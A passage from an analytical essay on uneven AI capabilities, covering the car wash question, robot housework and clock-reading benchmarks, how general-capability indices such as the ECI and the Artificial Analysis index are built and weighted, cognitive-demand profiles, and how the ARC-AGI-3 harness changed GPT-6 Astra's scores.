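The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, which a customer can reach on foot or by car. For the coffee shop, s falls along an S-shaped curve as the distance grows, as it should. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would have a flat curve for the car wash, because the car has to be there at any distance. Instead, all seven models had a curve of the same shape, but lower, so they treated the purpose of the trip as just one more consideration to weigh against the distance. Hiding the distance moved every model towards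 driving.

These scores measure a model's immediate answer, before it has generated any reasoning, so they may overstate how often it answers wrongly in ordinary use. The text around the question can also change the results greatly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres. With a short set of instructions on how to structure its reasoning, it was right in all 20 trials, and then in all of 100 more. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a real product, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

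A screenshot of one answer is therefore weak evidence either that a chatbot can't work out the right answer or that it reliably can. Metz calls the repair-shop version "essentially a trick question", and some people would presumably fall for it if they answered quickly. All of these experiments predate Astra's launch. A newer model that gets the car wash question right may have learned about it, since it attracted 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, so a fair test would need a new example of the same kind.

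### Robots and household errands

Robots often use a language model to decide what to do and a second model, trained on images and movements, to carry it out. When a robot fails to fetch something, the fault may lie in the language model, in the software that moves the limbs or in the limbs themselves. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate the language model's faults by testing only that model. The best language model scored 40%, compared with an average of 95% for people. The models were worst at planning movements in several steps and at understanding social situations.

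The language models caused that failure, not the hardware. Their role was like that of a paralysed person directing a helper, and they gave poor directions. Sharrock and colleagues also tested models with extra training in reasoning about physical settings, but the training didn't raise their scores. These results date from October 2025, though, and several generations of models have come out since.

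The humanoid robot benchmark that Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026 has language models do much more of the work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how nine models controlled a virtual Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The model writes code to direct the robot while a separate program keeps it balanced. The model gets five practice runs at each of the ten tasks and can save instructions from them for later. It then has to do the task in a scene with a different layout and lighting.

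GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at the piano, abacus and conveyor-belt tasks.

The models did much better at walking than at grasping, a difference that the total scores don't show. All nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Every time a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it. In a separate experiment, the testers warned the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still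 broke it at least once.

The robot exists only in software, so worn-out motors can't explain these failures. The models wrote the code that moved the fingers, so the failures are partly due to them. But fingers are hard to control through code, and a simulation may reproduce the contact between a finger and a sock badly. If skilled programmers could load the washing machine with the same simulated hands and commands, the failures would clearly be due to the models.

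An experiment with real robot arms shows how much control software can matter. Laurente-Ticong reports that a group called Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single response. Astra then succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of four minutes, and the cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. Ten attempts are few, but both rounds used the same model and arms, so the original software was probably responsible for many of the failures.

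Real homes are still much harder for robots than controlled settings. According to the AI Index, robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but at 12% of real household tasks. That comparison is from early 2026 and covers robots in general, including many that no language model controls.

### Why the gaps arise

According to the "blurry vision" hypothesis, these failures arise in the network that turns a picture into numbers. If that network discards the exact point where two lines meet, later reasoning can't recover it. The hypothesis predicts that failures will mostly involve fine detail, that they will disappear when someone describes the scene in words, and that a better image network will improve many visual tasks at once. But Grok's result on the eye charts suggests that a model can have the detail and not use it. In *Lost in the Grid*, replacing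 the picture with text barely changed the results, and the car wash question has no picture. Lost detail may well explain some mistakes about crossing lines, but it can't be the main cause of all these gaps.

A related possible explanation is that models retain the visual detail but don't connect it properly with language. ClockBench's developers suggest that clocks require reasoning about the image itself instead of a description of it, and *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* in Popular Science mentions that the position of clock hands is hard to put into words. Cazzaniga's results with image generators fit this explanation. For example, MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 whether the request gave the time in digits or described the hands precisely, but it got all nine images right when it had a drawing to copy.

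Another explanation is that the models have seen too few examples of the skill. Many photographs of clocks show 10:10, and this has clearly biased some models. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 72.88% of real photographs of clocks, although few showed that time. If missing examples are the main cause, a gap should close quickly once developers notice it and train for it. Illingworth explains the rise in ClockBench scores this way, since clocks have definite answers and anyone can generate as many labelled pictures as they like.

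The small network that matched the requested times so consistently for Güzelant and colleagues also supports this explanation. It comes from *It's About Time* (2021) and was trained on artificial clocks, then on unlabelled videos of real ones. Even a fairly simple network can learn to read clocks from enough varied examples. The network does less well on cases that take some reasoning. It read one clock as 6:51 when the time was 10:31, because the two hands were of similar length. A person would notice that the hand it took for the hour hand was too far from the 7 for 6:51 to be right.

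But a few thousand examples may not be enough to teach a general model to read clocks. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, gave GPT-4.1 extra training on clocks. According to the AI Index, training on 5,000 artificial images helped with familiar styles, but not with real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the two hands also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. The AI Index concludes that the main problem is combining several visual cues, not a shortage of data. That seems too strong, because 5,000 artificial clocks in familiar styles are a narrow set of data. The result does show that a model can get better at the kinds of clock it trained on without learning to read clocks in general.

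Another explanation is that developers prioritise tasks with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning. If so, the skills that a program can easily score should improve next. A simulator can check whether a dish is in the rack, so simulated housework should improve fairly soon, and the 25-point rise between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this. Housework in real kitchens should take longer to improve, because each attempt takes minutes and may break something. Social understanding should also lag, since no program can easily check whether a robot correctly judged what someone wanted.

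The car wash question fits the last two explanations best. People often write that short distances are better walked, but they rarely write that a car has to be present to be washed. A program could check the answer to any one such question, but there are endless facts that nobody writes down, and training on the car wash question won't necessarily help with the next one.

Lack of examples and developers' priorities together explain more of the evidence than lost visual detail does. If they are the main causes, most of the known gaps will probably close, and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, tells Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Skills nobody has measured may stay weak for longer. Researchers could test this with dials, since reading a pressure gauge or an ammeter takes much the same skill as reading a clock. If a future model matches people on ClockBench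 but still misreads gauges, its developers will have taught it to read clocks without fixing the underlying weakness.

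## What general-capability benchmarks measure and what they miss

Skills that a benchmark doesn't test can't affect its score. This matters most for indices that summarise a model's general capability in one number. The two main ones are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They combine benchmarks differently, but in both, work with text, code and documents counts for far more than skills like judging distances or loading a dishwasher.

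### Fitting one scale to many tests

Epoch built the ECI because benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so an old model and a new one have rarely taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on a common scale by assuming that every score follows one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

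C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. At a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and at a slope of 3 it scores 95%. A steep slope means the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so a model that can answer some of them needs only a small gain in ability to answer nearly all.

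Psychologists use similar formulas, known as item response theory, to estimate people's abilities from their answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead use a model's average score on each benchmark, because developers often don't publish the individual answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method compares models that share no tests. Two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

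| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not taken | 1 |
| B | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| C | Not taken | 50% | 4 |

A scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 1, and B scores 95%, which puts its ability at 3. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so B's ability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 4. C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4. C is therefore three units ahead of A, but this comparison depends entirely on B.

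With real data, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them for the published index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

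The formula gives each model a single ability score, so an uneven model and an even one can get the same result. Suppose five benchmarks all have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One model scores 95% on four text benchmarks and 5% on a visual one, while another scores 77% on all five. Both get an ability of about 1.2, because 77% is also the best single prediction for the uneven model. If Epoch left out the visual benchmark, the uneven model's ability would rise to 2.9, while the even model's would stay the same.

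The unevenness then shows up only in the differences between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

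A point on the scale is hard to interpret. Epoch thinks that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. In both cases, the statistical model determines the size of the steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since a scale without a practical unit can include many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

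Ho and colleagues tried to give the scale a practical meaning by comparing it with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Their ability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. But the time horizons come from software-related tasks, so the comparison mostly shows that two measures of computer work are correlated.

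### A weighted average

The Artificial Analysis index is much simpler. The company multiplies each test score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a test with a weight of 5% can change the total by at most five points. Artificial Analysis used these weights in version 4.3 of the index, from September 2026:

| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that last several weeks | 15% |
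| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from 44 occupations | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a computer's command line | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding made-up answers | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about professional documents | 10% |
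| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning about long texts | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 10% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% |

Someone at the company decides to weight office projects at 15% and physics at 10%. The ECI's weights also depend on human choices, because its fitting procedure works out how informative each benchmark is, but people choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, without adding any questions. Including ten coding benchmarks and one visual benchmark therefore amounts to deciding that coding matters more.

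A weighted average also can't be compared across versions of a benchmark. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. In September, the model scored 51 because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder.

### Astra's lead in September 2026

The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed how much the choice of tests matters. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays the company's first results, in which Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index but made large gains on a separate index for coding agents.

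On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf to the Intelligence Index and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy. It then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), from 9 September, gives Astra 53 points, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's lead over its predecessor, Sol, was either very small or six points, depending on the date the index was checked.

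Two tests seem to account for about four of those six points. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which adds 1.9 points to the total at a weight of 10%. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. If the score for avoiding made-up answers is 100% minus that rate, the improvement adds another two points. But on GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess.

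These revisions are reasonable. A test that every leading model passes no longer separates them, and the company says the changes bring the index closer to real work and make it harder to game. But the term "general capability" doesn't settle whether command-line work should count for 10% or 2%, and a six-point lead is small enough to depend on that weight.

The scores that go into an index can be unstable too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement. In about a day, OpenAI's reported score for Claude Fable 5.1 on the top tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal OpenAI test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software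 around it and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that Astra's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Epoch runs some evaluations itself, partly because developers may publish only favorable results.

### A general factor across models

Epoch AI's main argument for a single scale is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

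When people who do well on one test also tend to do well on others, psychologists infer a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between tests. Ilić and Gignac reported a general factor across language models in 2024. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

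The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, as expected of a general factor. For example, graduate science questions had a weight of 0.30 and the hardest FrontierMath problems had a weight of 0.19.

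The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for operating a computer and for office tasks, and negative weights for video questions, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding and computer-using agents. The remaining components were small enough to be noise.

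Epoch AI's analysis probably overstates the strength of the general factor because of how it fills in missing scores. Many models haven't been run on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar cases. If a model were unusually weak on a test it was never run on, this method would give it an ordinary score and hide the weakness.

### Why a general factor doesn't make a model general

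A correlation between tests measures how closely models' scores on them vary together, not how high the scores are. Suppose four models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics, and 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% at reading clocks. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation in them, but the best model misreads 96% of the clocks.

A task that every model fails doesn't affect the correlations. None of the nine models in the simulated robot test got any laundry into the washing machine, so their scores on that task are identical and can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis is therefore least able to reveal the most complete gaps in ability.

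The general factor may also have little to do with a shared ability. If researchers tested children aged four to sixteen, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because both increase with age. Release date plays a similar role for language models, since newer ones are usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period.

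Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's concentration on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

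Dhar and colleagues trace an older version of this dispute, about people, to the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman proposed the general factor. Thomson showed that test scores would be correlated even without any general ability, as long as each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them.

In the deep world, a model that keeps getting better at mathematics should eventually read gauges and judge distances without special training. In the contingent world, it will keep failing at these tasks until someone works on them specifically. Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether a benchmark of something unusual, which models can't have seen, follows the general factor. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the LMArena ranking but misread most clocks, fits the contingent world much better. But that is a single case, and Epoch suspects that benchmarks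 attract attention because leading models do badly on them.

### What the indices leave out

The current version of the Artificial Analysis index, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls it a "primarily text-based, English-language evaluation suite". Models that accept images receive some, such as the pages of professional documents and the pictures that go with some exam questions. The index doesn't include the company's separate measures of visual reasoning and speech, or its robot benchmark, so GPT-6.2 Astra's performance in the simulated kitchen doesn't affect its index score.

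The ECI is a little broader. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists the ECI's five groups of benchmarks as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None is specifically about perception or movement, but the data include some visual tests, such as GeoBench, the video benchmark Video-MME and a test of visual physics. A model needs only four benchmark results to get an ECI score, so it can get one without taking any visual tests.

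This outcome can arise without anyone intending it. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A test of whether people in a photograph could touch a light pole adds diversity, but few companies would pay for the answer. Artificial Analysis wants its index to reflect its customers' problems. Both aims are sensible for someone choosing office software, and they become a problem only when a reader takes "general capability" or "intelligence" literally.

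Adding a visual test to a weighted average wouldn't necessarily reveal a model's weakness on that test. Astra got 53.6% on the questions that included the light pole, almost the same as its index score of 53 in September. If Artificial Analysis had given those questions a weight of 10% and reduced the other weights in proportion, Astra's total would have stayed at 53. The average contains no information about how people do, so it treats 53.6% on questions that people answer at a glance like 53% on research physics and weeks of office work. A human comparison for each test, like the z-scores in the jaggedness index, would show the large gap between the model and ordinary people.

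### Construct validity

An index of coding, science and office work may measure those skills very well and still be a poor measure of general capability. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving theory exam, for example, may give very consistent results but reveal little about whether someone can park.

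Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made this argument in 2021, before today's indices existed. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, is named after a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that influential benchmarks are presented as similarly complete. Any benchmark is a limited collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes, so it can't stand for an open-ended ability such as understanding language or images in general. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that many were meant to measure abstract abilities, such as reasoning, without a clear or agreed definition.

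No finite test can cover everything, but that alone doesn't make general measurement impossible. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions if the pollsters choose them at random. Dhar and colleagues show mathematically that when a test covers n tasks, its guarantee about new tasks is tighter by a factor of about √n, so going from nine tasks to 36 would halve the margin of error. But the proof requires the tested tasks and the new ones to come from the same distribution, and nobody draws benchmarks at random from everything a person might do. Adding more coding and office tests will make predictions about coding and office work more precise, but it won't help predict how well a system does kitchen tasks.

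Ho and colleagues concede that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and are far from covering all economically useful work. Anyone who disagrees with their selection can apply the same method to other benchmarks, provided that enough models have been tested on them.

### Rating what each question demands

Testers can also learn more from existing benchmarks by identifying which abilities each question requires. ADeLe, a method from Zhou and colleagues, does this by having a language model apply written rubrics to each question. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) builds on ADeLe to profile six AI systems, and compares the idea to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is a good guide to how she will do at any height, but a success rate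 of 85% means little without the height of the bar.

The researchers began with 18 abilities and wrote a rubric for each, with demand levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). Roughly speaking, most adults could manage level 1, and only a small minority could manage level 5. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated 19,576 questions from 22 benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities, one involving attention and the other remembering to do things later, because the ratings for them disagreed so much. They merged the other 16 into eight because many questions required the same abilities together.

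The next step is to infer a system's abilities from the questions it got right. For each ability k that a question requires, the margin is the system's ability minus the demand:

margin_k = ability_k − demand_k

A formula called a soft minimum combines the margins into one number z, and σ(z) is the chance of a correct answer:

z = α − ln[(e^(−margin₁) + … + e^(−margin_K)) / K]

Here K is the number of abilities the question requires, and α is a constant shared by all systems. Suppose α is 0, and a system exceeds one demand by 3 but falls short of another by 1. Its chance of success would be 73% if only the average margin mattered and 27% if only the weakest ability mattered. The soft minimum gives 42%, so a weakness hurts more than it would in an average, but a strength can still make up for part of it.

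Prunty and colleagues chose this version of the formula by testing it on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. It recovered those abilities well, but the researchers had used the same formula to simulate the systems' answers. Whether real tasks combine abilities in this way is still an open question.

### The 2026 profiles

The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. The table gives the average estimates for all six.

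| Ability | Estimated level | Correct answers on questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

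Knowledge and language rank near the top, while the abilities for dealing with objects and actions are at the bottom. Object permanence, knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, comes last by a wide margin. As with the box-pushing puzzles, poor vision can't be the main reason for the low scores, because most of the questions were text.

All six profiles are similar, though planning is a partial exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, well above its own average of 3.70, while the next-best system scored only 2.37. Weak planning had looked typical of language models, but the strongest of the six apparently no longer had this weakness. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning were still among its weakest abilities. None of the six was a leading model by the end of 2026, so their low scores are little evidence about Astra or Gemini 4.

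### How far to trust the profiles

The estimates in the table differ greatly, but the percentages of correct answers are similar. Systems correctly answered 58.8% of the questions that require language and 57.3% of those that require planning. These percentages are close because almost every question requires both abilities. Most of the difference between the estimates of 4.02 and 1.99 therefore comes from the demand ratings and the formula, so the profile's reliability depends on them.

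It is also unclear whether levels for different abilities can be compared. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 4 on working memory is as hard as a demand of 4 on understanding other minds. But the most striking claim about the profiles, that these systems are much better at language than at object permanence, depends on such a comparison. Testing people on the same questions would help. If people also came out at 4 for language and 0.3 for object permanence, the gap would be due to the scale rather than a weakness of AI. The researchers propose to profile people but haven't yet done so.

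Using language models as raters risks circularity, and Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rubrics contain the judgement of human experts, and that classifying a question is a different task from answering it. Earlier research has also found good agreement between language models and human experts on this kind of rating. This defence is fair for most questions but weaker for the ones that matter most here. Rating the car wash question requires noticing that the car must be at the car wash. A model that overlooks this when answering would probably also overlook it when rating, and would then record a failure to keep track of the car as a failure at something else. Using a second rater helps only if it doesn't overlook the same things as the first.

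The questions limit what the profiles can show. None of them reached level 5 on any merged ability, and 97% of the language demands were at level 1 or 2, so they can't show much about the upper limit of a system's language ability. They also barely test perception, long plans or tool use. The six systems had no outside aids, and Prunty and colleagues note that a background program that keeps track of things could in effect supply object permanence.

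The researchers also ran a survey that may help explain why benchmarks neglect such abilities. They asked workers in six fields to design a "robot helper" for their most important activities by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. In the 410 responses they kept, planning, language and several kinds of memory got the most points in almost every field. Few people chose spatial reasoning or object permanence, although running a warehouse requires both. The researchers think people may overlook these abilities because they use them unconsciously, which is close to what Moravec said about seeing and moving. Benchmark designers are likewise unlikely to write many tests for a skill they have never noticed using.

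## The same model with and without memory and tools

Many aids might make up for a weakness, including a background program of the kind Prunty and colleagues mention. The best evidence on how much such aids matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in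 which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. To win, the player has to plan routes so that the ghosts hold switches open.

Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one. The score for a completed level depends on how many moves it took compared with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline moves ÷ moves used)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The total score is the average over all games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, only moves in the game count, so a system can reason or run programs between moves without lowering its score.

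This formula makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose a system completes three of six levels in every game, using twice as many moves as the human baseline. Those levels carry 6 of the 21 weight points, and the extra moves lower the score further, to about 7%. If the system completed only the first level of each game and used five times as many moves as the baseline, the most the official test allows, it would score 0.2%.

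### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people solved each game. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) changed this to "Humans score 100%", which sounds like a claim about the typical person.

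The typical person did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players completed every level in only 145 (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the human game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

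These figures are compatible because people who give up halfway still get credit for the levels they completed, while people who finish lose part of their score if they use extra moves. Someone who completes every level but uses 50% more moves than the baseline gets 44%. The baseline is also quite demanding, because it is the median for only the people who completed the level, and on hard levels those are the better players. The 48% covers only the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so the average tester might well score lower on the private games.

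A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing statistics to get a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, since the human figure measures whether anyone solved a game, while the AI figure is an average score that also penalises wasted moves. But the gap was real, because an average tester's 48% would still have been far above the score of any AI model at launch.

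### The dispute over the harness

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, on the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the causes in 160 replays of two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out how it could help them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves despite a wrong theory of what clicking did. It applied the same theory to the second level and never recovered.

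ARC Prize interpreted these failures as weaknesses in the models' reasoning. In July, OpenAI examined replays of its own GPT-5.6 Sol and found another possible cause. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A board has 4,096 squares, so at most about 42 boards fit within that limit. One level in the public set takes people about 50 moves, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

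OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

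This is good evidence that forgetting had held Sol back, since the model and the games stayed the same. But OpenAI gives only the combined effect on the score, so it isn't clear how much each setting contributed. The result also makes ARC Prize's analysis less certain, because a player who loses their train of thought after every move may look much like one who can't form a theory. It doesn't refute the analysis, which covered other models, and Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

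ARC Prize had kept the official harness minimal so that it would measure the models and not the skill of the people who write software for them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize also published a program that gets 100% on every public game just by replaying human moves.

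These examples are a strong case against software written for particular games, but a much weaker one against OpenAI's two settings, which any developer can use for any task. ARC Prize argues more convincingly that a single minimal interface allows a direct comparison between companies. It now reports scores under both conditions.

### Astra's scores at each setting

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with its Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which uses the same two settings as OpenAI's July test. It ran the test at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

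| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
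| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, nearly the same gap. The best setting in the Provider Adapter may have scored highest by luck, since all six scores are within about three points of each other and ARC Prize gives no margin of error.

OpenAI's launch table contains a more misleading comparison. It puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol ran in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

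The harness alone doesn't explain the 99.9%, so TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra is clearly a much better player, and it also does much better when it has access to its earlier reasoning.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in move efficiency even after AI learned to finish the games.

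### Reasoning set to "none"

The last row of the table is the most surprising. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it got at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

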